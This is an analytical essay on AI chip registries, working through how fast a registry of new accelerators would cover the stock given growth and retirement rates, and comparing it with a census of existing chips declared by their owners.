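# Chip turnover and the timing of an AI chip registry

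## What a chip registry records and how the stock of AI chips turns over

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for AI calculations in data centers. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), is the best-known example, and Google makes its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A chip registry is a record of who owns accelerators and where they keep them. No general registry of this kind seems to exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024) knew of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips then in existence when they surveyed ways for governments to check one another's AI projects in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

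The easiest registry to start would include only chips made after a certain date. It would start empty, then cover a growing share of the chips in use as data-center owners buy new chips and, after some years, scrap or permanently switch off old ones. How soon it becomes useful depends on the pace of that turnover.

### Why anyone would want the list

Building a leading AI model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost, but computing power comes from physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing computing power on that difference. Large-scale training needs thousands of chips in buildings that draw a lot of electricity, so outsiders can notice it. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, and computing power can be measured by counting chips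 and multiplying by their speed. A few firms also dominate several steps of chip production. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a registry could leave out nearly all of the world's electronics.

Governments might use the list to help enforce export controls. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the rules. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. A domestic regulator might also use the list to see which companies own enough chips to train a powerful model.

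The most demanding use of a chip registry is to help enforce a halt to AI development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for such a halt, led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations that go into training) and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. They estimate that 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach 10²² FLOP. If 1,600 H100s worked together as efficiently as the 16, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a week and would cost about $50 million. A hidden stock of that size would be small for an industry that builds single sites with the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s.

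Inspectors can visit or disable AI chips only if someone knows where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart write that, during a halt, governments can be confident that no covert, dangerous development is going on if nearly all AI chips are accounted for and those chips are verifiably doing something else. A registry serves the first condition. Intelligence agencies could find the largest data centers without a registry, from their footprint and power draw, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work for smaller ones. AI chips look much like other computers from a distance, and better distributed training methods may let several scattered sites work as one. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking the chips to searching for data centers.

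All of this assumes that dangerous AI will keep needing a lot of specialized hardware. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or distributed training changed that. Chips with strong built-in controls may be a second exception, because governments might be able to restrain them without knowing where they are. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that secure versions were at least two years away.

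### From the factory to the scrapyard

Sastry and colleagues gave an early description of the design, which they called an international AI chip registry. An accelerator made in Taiwan, for example, would get a unique physical identifier during production. The seller would report each sale to a ledger as the chip passed from its maker to a server builder, a distributor, a reseller and finally the cloud company that installs it. Auditors would then compare the ledger with the chips they find on the racks, and if a chip is missing, the last recorded holder would have to account for it. Belfield calls this a chain of custody and expects it to give each firm a reason to be careful about its customers. He also thinks a basic registry could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC (the Taiwanese firm that leads in manufacturing AI chips), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

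In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) separate a registry of what factories produce and sell from a custody record for each finished chip. Auditors could compare the two totals to see how many chips are missing from the custody records.

The final entry in a chip's record should be its destruction. An owner who no longer needs a chip may sell, store or destroy it, and only destruction ensures that nobody can use it again. If a registry accepted the owner's word, an owner sending a chip to a hidden data center could simply report it as scrapped.

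Sastry and colleagues did not know how to add an identifier cheaply without harming the chip, though they mentioned techniques for fingerprinting a physical device. They worried more that a corrupt or oppressive government could exploit the record than that someone could secretly manufacture "ghost chips", since an advanced chip factory is so hard to build. They wanted answers on privacy, including how far to exempt small buyers, before anyone committed to the scheme.

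The 2025 treaty draft is much stricter. Each country would submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to one another. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from an international technical body, and broken or surplus chips would count as working until that body certified their destruction. Groups of chips with no more computing power than 16 H100s could stay outside the declared facilities.

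Sastry and colleagues' registry tracks new chips from the factory, while Scher and colleagues start with the chips already in data centers. Tracking new chips is simpler because few plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips; Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20. Existing chips must first be found, perhaps through a one-time census based on makers' records, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests.

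### Records and checks

A registry entry is a claim about which company owns a chip and which building it is in. Location verification is a technical check of the claimed location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists registries and location verification as separate mechanisms and compares the registry to nuclear material accountancy, the records states use to track uranium and plutonium.

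The most developed remote check times a chip's reply to a trusted server. The server sends a cryptographic challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A slow reply is weaker evidence of distance, because ordinary network delays can also cause it. The main weakness is that anyone who extracts the key can have a different machine answer as the chip.

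Inspectors can also check chips in person. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that of the five kinds of location check he and his colleagues had assessed, only physical inspection and the timing method were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In their simulations, the timing method was more cost-effective. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips, however. If an owner had secretly moved 5% of a large declared holding, a random sample of 60 chips would reveal at least one missing chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

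American policy has so far moved more toward checking chips than toward recording them. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors and to tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. It also reports that Nvidia has decided to require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its tracking technology. Both measures target chips that buyers acquire legally abroad and then divert to China, so they are narrower than a registry of every accelerator and its owner.

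### A hundred chips

The stock is the number of accelerators in service at a given date. Shipments, the newly delivered chips, add to it, and retirements reduce it:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + shipments − retirements

Suppose the world has 100 chips in service and each lasts exactly five years. Every year, owners scrap the oldest 20 and buy 20 new ones, so there are 20 of each age. A registry opens today and records only new chips. The 100 chips already sold, called legacy chips, stay outside it.

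A year from now, 20 legacy chips have been scrapped and 20 registered ones have replaced them. Coverage, the share of the stock that is in the registry, is 20%. It reaches 40% after two years and 60% after three. At the end of the fifth year, the last legacy chip is gone and coverage is 100%, without anyone having had to search for old chips.

Real owners do not scrap chips strictly in order of age. If they scrapped 20 chips a year at random, about 33 of the original 100 would still be running after five years (100 × 0.8⁵), and coverage would be 67%. The number of chips scrapped each year is the same in both cases, so that number alone does not determine how long the legacy chips stay in use. A chip resold to another company also remains in the stock, even though it has left its first owner's data center. The usual estimate is that accelerators last several years, though people disagree about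 the exact figure.

### Counting chips or counting computing power

The example treats all chips as equal, and they are far from it. Newer models usually do more calculations per second, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimated shipments, uses this definition:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

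The 8-bit format is a compact way of storing numbers that is now common in AI work. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). These are theoretical speeds, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ.

Now let the 100 legacy chips be H100s and let every new chip be as fast as a TPUv7. The turnover is the same as before, but the two ways of measuring coverage come apart (all figures are arithmetic on the invented example):

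| Years after the start | Legacy chips | Registered chips | Coverage in chips | Coverage in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 20% | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 40% | 61% |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 60% | 78% |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

The registry contains half of the chips after two and a half years, and half of the computing power after only about a year and a half. The computing power figure matters for limits on large training runs, which restrict computing power. Under the 2025 treaty draft, about seven TPUv7s would reach the threshold of 16 H100e. The chip count matters for inspectors, because 80 old chips take as much work to find as 80 new ones.

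The example also holds the stock at 100, while the real stock grows quickly. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all computing power even if no chip ever wore out. Its totals count chips delivered, some of which may not yet be running, and do not subtract retirements. If similar growth continued for two more years, a registry that started today would then include most of the world's computing power. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect any newly designed chip to take more than a year to become a large part of the total.

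The same growth increases how much a registry misses if it starts late. Even in the example of 100 chips, a one-year delay leaves 20 new chips unrecorded, and because they are the youngest, they stay in service longest, so full coverage comes after six years instead of five. In a growing stock, more chips are also added in the missed years than in any earlier year. At the pace Epoch AI describes, a two-year delay would leave more computing power unregistered than exists today. How soon would a registry of new chips cover most of the real stock, how much would a late start miss, and for how long?

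## The case for registering new chips now

Every accelerator passes through a few companies before anyone can use it, and after that it can go almost anywhere. People who want a registry to start with new chips base their argument on this, because a government can count chips at the factory without having to search for them. Chips made before the registry starts will wear out, and newer ones will outnumber them long before then.

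### Few factories, many buyers

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks in AI chip production. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that frontier accelerators need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Chip design is nearly as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* attributes more than 60% of all AI computing power to Nvidia's chips and much of the rest to Google's and Amazon's. Belfield points out that each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip depend on a single company.

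Finding chips after the sale is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can pick out data centers of about 10,000 H100e because they need large and unusual cooling plants. But 100 H100e fit into a 12-meter container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. A new-chip registry avoids that search because it doesn't cover chips that already have an owner.

### What the proposals say

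*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the most detailed early plan, proposing a "chip owner directory" as part of a system for checking large training runs. The directory relies on the same chain of custody as the registry that Sastry and colleagues describe, but monitors would first count the output of the advanced factories to know how many chips they must account for. Inspectors would ask to see chips drawn at random from the directory, which would test both the directory and the owner. Shavit expects data-center operators, the main buyers, to cope well with this because they are large organizations that can track and report transfers of expensive equipment.

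Al Ramiah and colleagues also want each chip registered when it is made, with a cryptographic identifier. Auditors would compare registry entries with factory logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies. Customs officers could seize undeclared chips, and suppliers could withhold firmware updates from owners who break the rules. The researchers think only an automated system could track the chips, because factories make millions of them a year and anyone can carry one.

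Koopmanschap and Barten make the strongest claim about what complete tracking of new chips would achieve. They propose following every accelerator from fabrication to installation in a monitored building, refusing by default any transfer out of the system, and halting production at any factory that nobody can track. If this works, they argue, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement begins, because no new chips can reach a hidden site afterwards.

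A registry needs some way to tell one chip from another. Sastry and colleagues left this as an open problem in 2024, but it may be a smaller problem than they thought. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post by nacicankaya, describes an identifier that the factory writes into the chip by blowing tiny fuses. An owner can blow more fuses but cannot choose a new number without opening the package and rebuilding the circuit with a focused ion beam. A laboratory can look for traces of that work. TSMC could also publish a cryptographic commitment to its list of identifiers, a short code that reveals none of them but would expose any later change to the list.

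The proposals also agree that a registry can come early. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year, although their version goes beyond new chips by asking owners to declare what they already have. Belfield makes unique identifiers and a registry the first of four phases, and puts security features on the chips themselves third because engineers still have to develop them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds a reason to register widely even before anyone knows which chips are dangerous. Managing the records costs little, and having them makes it far easier to add stricter oversight later. A regulator can easily remove harmless chips from a registry but may never find dangerous ones that nobody recorded.

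These proposals contain much less about how quickly old chips stop mattering. Shavit concedes that governments may be unable to locate the hundreds of thousands of AI chips already sold by 2023, and adds only that their importance "may gradually decrease with Moore's Law", the long trend toward denser and faster chips. Shavit also writes that the sooner hardware security features are introduced, the more chips they can apply to, and the same reasoning holds for a registry. Koopmanschap and Barten expect most existing chips to enter the system through owners' declarations, so they do not rely on turnover. The claim that turnover would complete the registry's coverage therefore needs its own calculation. The formulas that follow and the numbers calculated from them are arithmetic and do not come from any of these papers.

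### If owners retire chips at random

Suppose owners retire a constant fraction of the chips in service each year, regardless of age, and the stock grows at a constant rate. Let g be the growth rate and d the retirement rate, both compounded continuously. A stock that grows by a factor of 2.5 each year has g = ln 2.5 = 0.916. With d = 0.2, about 18% of the chips leave service in a year.

Let S be the stock on the day the registry opens, when every chip in it is a legacy chip. After t years:

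stock = S × e^(gt)

legacy chips still in service = S × e^(−dt)

legacy share of the stock = e^(−dt) ÷ e^(gt) = e^(−(g + d)t)

Every other chip left the factory after the registry opened. If the registry includes all of those, then

**coverage = 1 − e^(−(g + d)t)**

Retirement removes legacy chips and growth shrinks their share of the stock, so the formula adds the two rates. With no growth and a retirement rate of d = 0.2, coverage takes 3.5 years to reach half and 11.5 years to reach 90%. If the stock grows 2.5-fold each year, coverage at the same retirement rate reaches half in seven and a half months and 90% in 2.1 years. Growth accounts for more than four-fifths of the combined rate (0.916 out of 1.116). Doubling the retirement rate to 0.4 would bring the halfway point forward by only five weeks and the 90% point by about four months.

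The formula works in chips or in H100e, as long as g measures growth in the same unit. Growth is faster in H100e, so coverage rises faster too. The figure of 2.5 is a round assumption, and is lower than Epoch AI's estimate that total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022.

### If every chip lasts equally long

The assumption of random retirement awkwardly implies that a few legacy chips stay in service forever. At d = 0.2, 14% of legacy chips would still be running after ten years. The opposite assumption is that every chip lasts exactly L years and then stops.

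Let A be the rate of shipments, in chips per year, on the day the registry opens, and let shipments grow at rate g. At time s they run at A × e^(gs) per year. Adding them up between two dates (an integral) gives

shipments from a to b = (A ÷ g) × (e^(gb) − e^(ga))

The registry contains everything shipped between its opening and the present, from 0 to t:

registered chips = (A ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

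The stock contains everything shipped in the last L years, from t − L to t:

stock = (A ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − e^(g(t − L)))

Divide the first by the second, cancel A ÷ g, and multiply top and bottom by e^(−gt). Up to year L,

**coverage = (1 − e^(−gt)) ÷ (1 − e^(−gL))**

After year L, coverage is 100%. With no growth, the registry gains A chips a year and the stock stays at A × L, so coverage is t ÷ L, as in the example of 100 chips.

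Epoch AI considers a service life of three to six years likely for Nvidia's chips. If chips last five years and shipments stay constant, a registry of new chips would cover half the stock in use after 2.5 years and 90% after 4.5. If shipments grow 2.5-fold each year, it would cover half after about 0.75 years and 90% after about 2.4.

The denominator corrects for retired chips, and this correction is small when growth is fast. For L = 5 and g = 0.916, the denominator is 0.99, so it changes coverage by about 1%. If chips never wore out, the denominator would be 1 and coverage would still reach 90% after two and a half years.

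The table gives the years until coverage reaches half and then 90%, for several growth rates and service lives.

| Growth of shipments per year | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 5 years | Chips never retire |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 / 2.70 | 2.50 / 4.50 | never |
| 1.3 times | 1.21 / 2.57 | 1.73 / 4.09 | 2.64 / 8.78 |
| 2 times | 0.83 / 2.23 | 0.96 / 2.96 | 1.00 / 3.32 |
| 2.5 times | 0.69 / 2.02 | 0.75 / 2.42 | 0.76 / 2.51 |

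In the bottom row, cutting the service life from five years to three lets the registry reach half coverage three weeks sooner and 90% coverage just under five months sooner. If shipments did not grow, the same cut would save one year and 1.8 years. Rapid growth in annual shipments is therefore the main reason a registry would fill up quickly, and the rapid obsolescence of AI chips is a lesser one.

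That conclusion depends on fast growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cites an estimate by Sevilla and colleagues that the number of AI chips made each year could grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 annually until 2030. If the factor is 1.3, service life matters a good deal, because coverage in chips reaches 90% after 2.6 years if chips last three years and after 4.1 years if they last five. Someone who wants to know which companies hold most of the computing power can use the lower rows of the table, but an inspector who has to account for individual machines may have to use the second row.

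A registry of new chips would probably cover half the stock quickly even if growth stopped, but covering 90% quickly requires growth to continue. Suppose shipments had been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, then stayed flat from the day the registry opened. Past growth would have made the stock young: with five-year lives, all the chips in service would equal only 1.08 years of shipments at the current rate. Coverage would therefore reach half after a little more than a year. It would reach 90% only after about 4.4 years, because most legacy chips would have years of service left and shipments would no longer be growing to outnumber them.

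### What a year of delay costs

Now let the registry open s years late and measure coverage at a fixed date, T years from today. New chips have had only T − s years in which to replace the others, so under random retirement

unregistered share at T = e^(−(g + d)(T − s)) = e^(−(g + d)T) × e^((g + d)s)

The first factor is the share of chips that would have been unregistered if registration had started immediately. The second accounts for delay. Each year of delay multiplies the unregistered share by e^(g + d), which is 3.05 when the stock grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and d = 0.2.

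The threefold penalty comes from multiplying two factors. After a year's wait, the stock is 2.5 times as large, so the registry begins with 2.5 times as many legacy chips. Those chips have also had one year less to retire by the later date, which raises the number remaining by a further factor of 1.22. If the industry were not growing, only the factor of 1.22 would apply, and there would be much less reason to hurry.

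If chips have fixed service lives, delaying the registry delays full coverage by the same amount of time, as in the example of 100 chips. The next table shows both versions four years from today, assuming growth of 2.5 times a year. The second version also assumes five-year lives.

| Registry opens | Unregistered after 4 years, random retirement | Unregistered after 4 years, fixed lives | Last legacy chip retires, fixed lives |
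|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.2% | 1.6% | year 5 |
| 1 year late | 3.5% | 5.4% | year 6 |
| 2 years late | 11% | 15% | year 7 |
| 3 years late | 33% | 39% | year 8 |

The first year of delay loses two to four percentage points, and the third loses more than twenty. A government that postpones the registry one year at a time would lose more with each postponement than with the last, at least if it has a particular date in mind.

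The stock of AI chips has grown a great deal since Shavit's proposal. In March 2023 Shavit treated ten million AI chips as more than five times the world's 2022 stock, which puts that stock below two million. Koopmanschap and Barten now use a figure of 20.2 million. The two counts may not include the same models, but they suggest that a registry of new chips opened in March 2023 would now be missing only about a tenth of the stock.

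Fast growth also weakens the argument, because it helps a late registry catch up. A registry that opens two years from now would reach 90% coverage about two years after that, and it would reach every milestone exactly two years later than one that starts immediately. If nobody needs the records before the 2030s, the unregistered share could be small either way. The case for starting now is much stronger if governments might need the records at short notice.

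The clearest example would be a halt to chip production, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the last resort if tracking fails. After a halt, no new chips would enter the registry. With five-year chip lives and growth of 2.5 times a year, a registry opened today would contain 85% of the stock if production stopped in two years. A registry opened a year from now would contain 61%, and one opened on the day of the halt would stay empty. If owners then retired chips at random, the first two figures would stay the same, since registered and unregistered chips would disappear at the same rate. If owners retired the oldest chips first, coverage would rise slowly as the unregistered chips reached the end of their lives.

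### Chips the registry misses

Both formulas assume that the registry records every new chip. Suppose it records only a fraction c of them, and that missed chips last as long as the others. Under random retirement,

**coverage = c × (1 − e^(−(g + d)t))**

and the second formula takes the same factor. The part in brackets never exceeds 1, so coverage never exceeds c. No amount of turnover gets a registry that records 90% of new chips past 90% coverage.

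This hardly matters for the first couple of years, because legacy chips are a much larger gap than missed new ones. But if a stock of 100 chips grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, with d = 0.2 and c = 0.95, then after three years about 55 of the original 100 are still running, while roughly 75 newer chips are also missing from the records. The missed new chips outnumber the legacy chips after about 2.7 years, and their number keeps growing with the industry. From then on, the registry's managers would gain more by recording new chips properly than by searching for old ones.

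How close c could come to 1 is uncertain. Factories seem the least likely source of gaps. Sastry and colleagues mention that monitors could catch a factory that under-reports its output by putting instruments on the production machines or looking for undeclared purchases of materials. Gaps are more likely to arise between the factory and the data center. Shavit worried in 2023 that the plants that cut and package chips were less concentrated than the factories. Koopmanschap and Barten are less concerned because TSMC dominates the packaging used for frontier accelerators, but they accept that stealing chips in transit becomes more attractive if a small number is enough to break the rules.

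Some gaps would come from the rules themselves. Shavit would exempt the small share of data-center chips that individuals buy. A larger gap is possible in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts Huawei among the five major vendors, but Huawei is not among the six companies in Belfield's minimum registry. If China stayed out, c could not exceed the share of chips made by everyone else.

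Smuggling would leave a different kind of gap, because a smuggled chip would usually have an entry from the factory that gives the wrong owner or location. Anyone using the registry for inspections would have to count that chip as missing. Tavenner cites an estimate of 450,000 smuggled chips, about 2% of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide. Smuggling alone would put c at roughly 0.98.

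Governments would mostly get better coverage by opening an imperfect registry now than by perfecting it first. With the same growth and retirement rates as before, a registry that starts today and always misses 10% of new chips has higher coverage for the first 2.7 years than a flawless one that starts in a year. The flawless one then overtakes it. The early registry would do better still if its managers fixed the faults after a year, which they could. For every 100 chips in service at the start, about 99 would by then be missing from its records: 82 legacy chips and 17 newer ones that it failed to register. A flawless registry opening on that day would have to wait for 250 legacy chips to retire.

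## The case for registering old and new chips through their owners

Every legacy chip has an owner, and a government could order owners to declare their chips. If most of them complied, a registry that opened two years late would not have to wait for legacy chips to retire. It would soon list nearly the same chips as one that opened on time.

The way to register both old and new chips through their owners is to start with a chip census, a one-time count of existing chips. Owners would then report purchases, sales and disposals of chips of any age. Proponents of a census don't offer it as a reason to wait. Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the measures that need work in advance, and Scher and colleagues want governments to begin now. But if a census works well, a late start does much less damage than the growth formulas imply.

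### How a census would work

A census would begin with the owners. The 2025 treaty draft would require anyone with a cluster above 16 H100 equivalents to declare it to the national authorities. Scher and colleagues propose checking these declarations against several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server builders such as Dell and Supermicro. A company that bought 10,000 chips and declared 8,000 would have to explain what happened to the other 2,000. They argue that even a secret government project probably bought its chips from a supplier that kept records.

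Export-control files are another source. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, already holds the quantities and end users that exporters name in their filings and license applications. But these files show cumulative shipments, not what is in a building today, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. BIS record-keeping rules don't require most owners to keep an inventory log. The exception is approved data-center operators, called Data Center Validated End Users, who must keep such logs and report twice a year. BIS could extend that duty to other owners.

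Inspectors would then visit and check the owner's list against the serial numbers on a random sample of chips. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a check that requires no visit. BIS would draw serial numbers at random from a central registry, and the owners would have to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that had left the country would be hard to produce in time.

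Under the treaty draft's timetable, authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering clusters between 16 and 100 H100e would take up to two years, and authorities would never register single chips. Scher and colleagues expect most chips to enter the register early, because a few very large clusters hold most of them. They base this on a statistical curve fitted to data on AI supercomputers, which would not include a well-hidden site. Their timetable also assumes that governments were already monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100e before the treaty took effect.

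Small owners may need persuading. Governments could buy their chips, or let them keep ownership while the chips run in a monitored building with subsidized electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them and uses them in secret.

Scher and Thiergart describe two registries that could hold the results. One lists chips by owner and location, and the other lists data centers, including some that have no AI chips but could house them later. For data centers, they suggest a threshold of about one megawatt of power, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s. This would cover thousands of buildings, perhaps tens of thousands.

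Scher and Thiergart rate both registries as highly feasible within a year, but they mean only that they know of no major technical obstacle. The rating also assumes that governments around the world want the registry as badly as the United States wanted security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates. Less than a year is therefore a guess at how fast determined governments could build the system, and it gives little indication of how many chips they would find. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about coverage, expecting new laws and the small number of chipmakers to help locate "a significant fraction" of existing chips.

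### Who owns the legacy chips

Onni Aarne and James Petrie are more confident in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They think a census could reach very high coverage relatively easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold the vast majority of data-center AI chips in a limited number of large sites, and export controls already require those companies to keep records.

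A few companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, which supports registering chips through their owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents, up from 63% at the start of 2024. This growing concentration has made a chip census easier. The data do not include every owner and are weaker for the years before 2023.

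Google holds computing power equivalent to about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that comes from its own TPUs. About a fifth of the world's AI computing power is therefore in chips owned by the company that designed them, with no distributor or reseller in between. Epoch AI reached these figures by dividing estimated chip sales among owners, using company accounts, analysts' figures and its own research on large data centers. A government that can demand the actual records should get more accurate figures.

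If all five companies declared all their chips and nobody else did, the census would cover 71% of computing power, measured in H100e. To reach 90%, it would also have to find about two-thirds of the computing power that everyone else owns (19 of the remaining 29 percentage points). To reach 99%, it would have to find 97% of it. Getting the five companies' declarations might take only a few letters to their lawyers, but covering the last few percentage points would mean searching universities, small cloud companies and foreign governments.

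A 99% census would also need an agreement with China. Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips, so without Chinese cooperation a census would fall just short of 95% even if everyone else reported honestly. A 90% census looks possible for the United States and its allies on their own.

A chip's owner is also not always its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so an inspector could learn from a registry of owners which building to visit, but not whose model is training there.

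### Recalling and refitting old chips

A late start creates another problem besides missing records. If governments eventually require new chips to have built-in controls, the legacy chips won't have them. Aarne and Petrie hope that owners could send back some of these chips after the census to be refitted with a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, a secure second processor that sits with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and can prove what the chip is doing or restrict it.

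Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to two years to develop a version that fits beside an existing chip, then another year to mass-produce and install it. This would be quicker than redesigning the AI chip, because the added processor can be much slower and simpler. Scher and colleagues think development will take another two to five years, but that refitting could take one or two years "if chips are already being tracked".

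That condition limits how much refitting can make up for a late start. Refitting a chip requires physical access, and an owner who hid a chip from the census will not send it in, so technicians can refit only the chips that the census finds.

### What a census would miss

Sales records go out of date when chips change hands. Nvidia sells some chips directly to their users, but others pass through server builders, a few large distributors and then small resellers scattered around the world. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that nobody could feasibly trace every chip through all its sales.

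Rapid growth makes this less serious than it sounds, because it keeps the stock young. With the earlier assumptions (growth of 2.5 times a year and random retirement at d = 0.2), only 11% of chips in service are more than two years old, and 3.5% are more than three. Suppose chips pass to an unrecorded owner at a rate r per year. Averaging over chips of all ages gives

**share of chips still with their last recorded owner = (g + d) ÷ (g + d + r)**

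If about 5% of chips are resold each year without being recorded (r = 0.05), the records still show the right owner for 96% of chips. If the stock grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year, the figure would be 90%, and with no growth it would be 80%. The 5% resale rate is invented, since there seems to be no public figure for it. The formula suggests that outdated records alone would not ruin a census while the industry is growing fast.

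Dishonest owners are a bigger problem. Random sampling can catch an owner who has secretly moved listed chips, but not one who left chips off its list, because every chip on the list will be where it should be. Sales records may reveal the unlisted chips, but the owner can claim it scrapped them before the census.

Inspectors could sometimes challenge that story. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced only about 0.45% a year because of faults. Inspectors would therefore have reason to question an owner who claimed to have lost 5% of its nearly new chips. It would be much harder to catch a false claim that five-year-old chips were scrapped because they earned less than their electricity cost. Verified disposal, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also proposes, would not help with chips that left service before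 the rule began, because they would have no disposal certificates.

Electricity use may reveal undeclared chips in a declared building. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a site's power draw with what its declared chips should need, but warn that this is difficult where old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers, share a building. This method also doesn't help find undeclared buildings. Intelligence agencies can probably find the largest of these, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they could find sites even as large as 1,000 H100e.

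Nuclear inspectors have trusted declarations too much before. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because it relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities. The agency later began to judge each country on a much wider range of information. Inspectors can also be misled during a visit. A 2026 American indictment alleges that three men connected with Supermicro showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already gone to China.

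Aarne and Petrie accept that a census would be very unlikely to cover every chip and could not rule out secret government data centers, since governments can press companies to falsify their records. They still expect the unaccounted-for chips to dwindle until they are comparable to other marginal sources of computing power, such as gaming chips in private hands. That may be good enough for a rule about the very largest AI projects, but it is less adequate for a treaty concerned with as few as 16 H100s.

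### New chips also change hands

Most of these weaknesses apply to a registry of new chips too. The factory can confirm who has a chip only until the first sale. After that, Belfield's registry depends on sellers and resellers to report each transfer, and the licenses in *Superintelligence Strategy* depend on sellers to name the recipient and any intended transfers. A reseller's lie makes the records equally wrong whether the chip was made in 2024 or 2027. If 5% of registered chips passed each year to owners who reported nothing, the accuracy of a new-chip registry would fall toward 96%, the same as that of the old sales records.

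For this reason, Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors make random visits to the registered owners of chips with and without the new security hardware. For older chips, which lack it, the inspector would check that the owner still controls the chip and has not added it to a powerful unregistered cluster.

A new-chip registry has the advantage of a complete factory list to check against. But if nacicankaya is right that TSMC already has an identifier for every AI chip it has made, governments could also get a factory list for most legacy chips by asking TSMC.

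A census can't make up for a lack of rules at the time a chip was sold. A reseller who must report a sale will ask for the buyer's name and address that week. If no one asks the reseller until four years later, the reseller may have lost touch with the buyer, or the buyer may have gone out of business. Under current American rules, Nvidia and the server builders are generally not responsible for what happens after a distributor resells their products, unless they know that the reseller plans to divert them, so they have had little reason to keep the kind of records a census would need.

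### What remains of the case for an early start

A census that finds 90% of legacy chips gives a registry, on its first day, the coverage that a registry of new chips alone would take 2.1 years to reach. For a 99% census, the equivalent is 4.1 years (ln 100 ÷ 1.116). So if the census is good and nobody needs the records for several years, a delay of a year or two reduces coverage only slightly.

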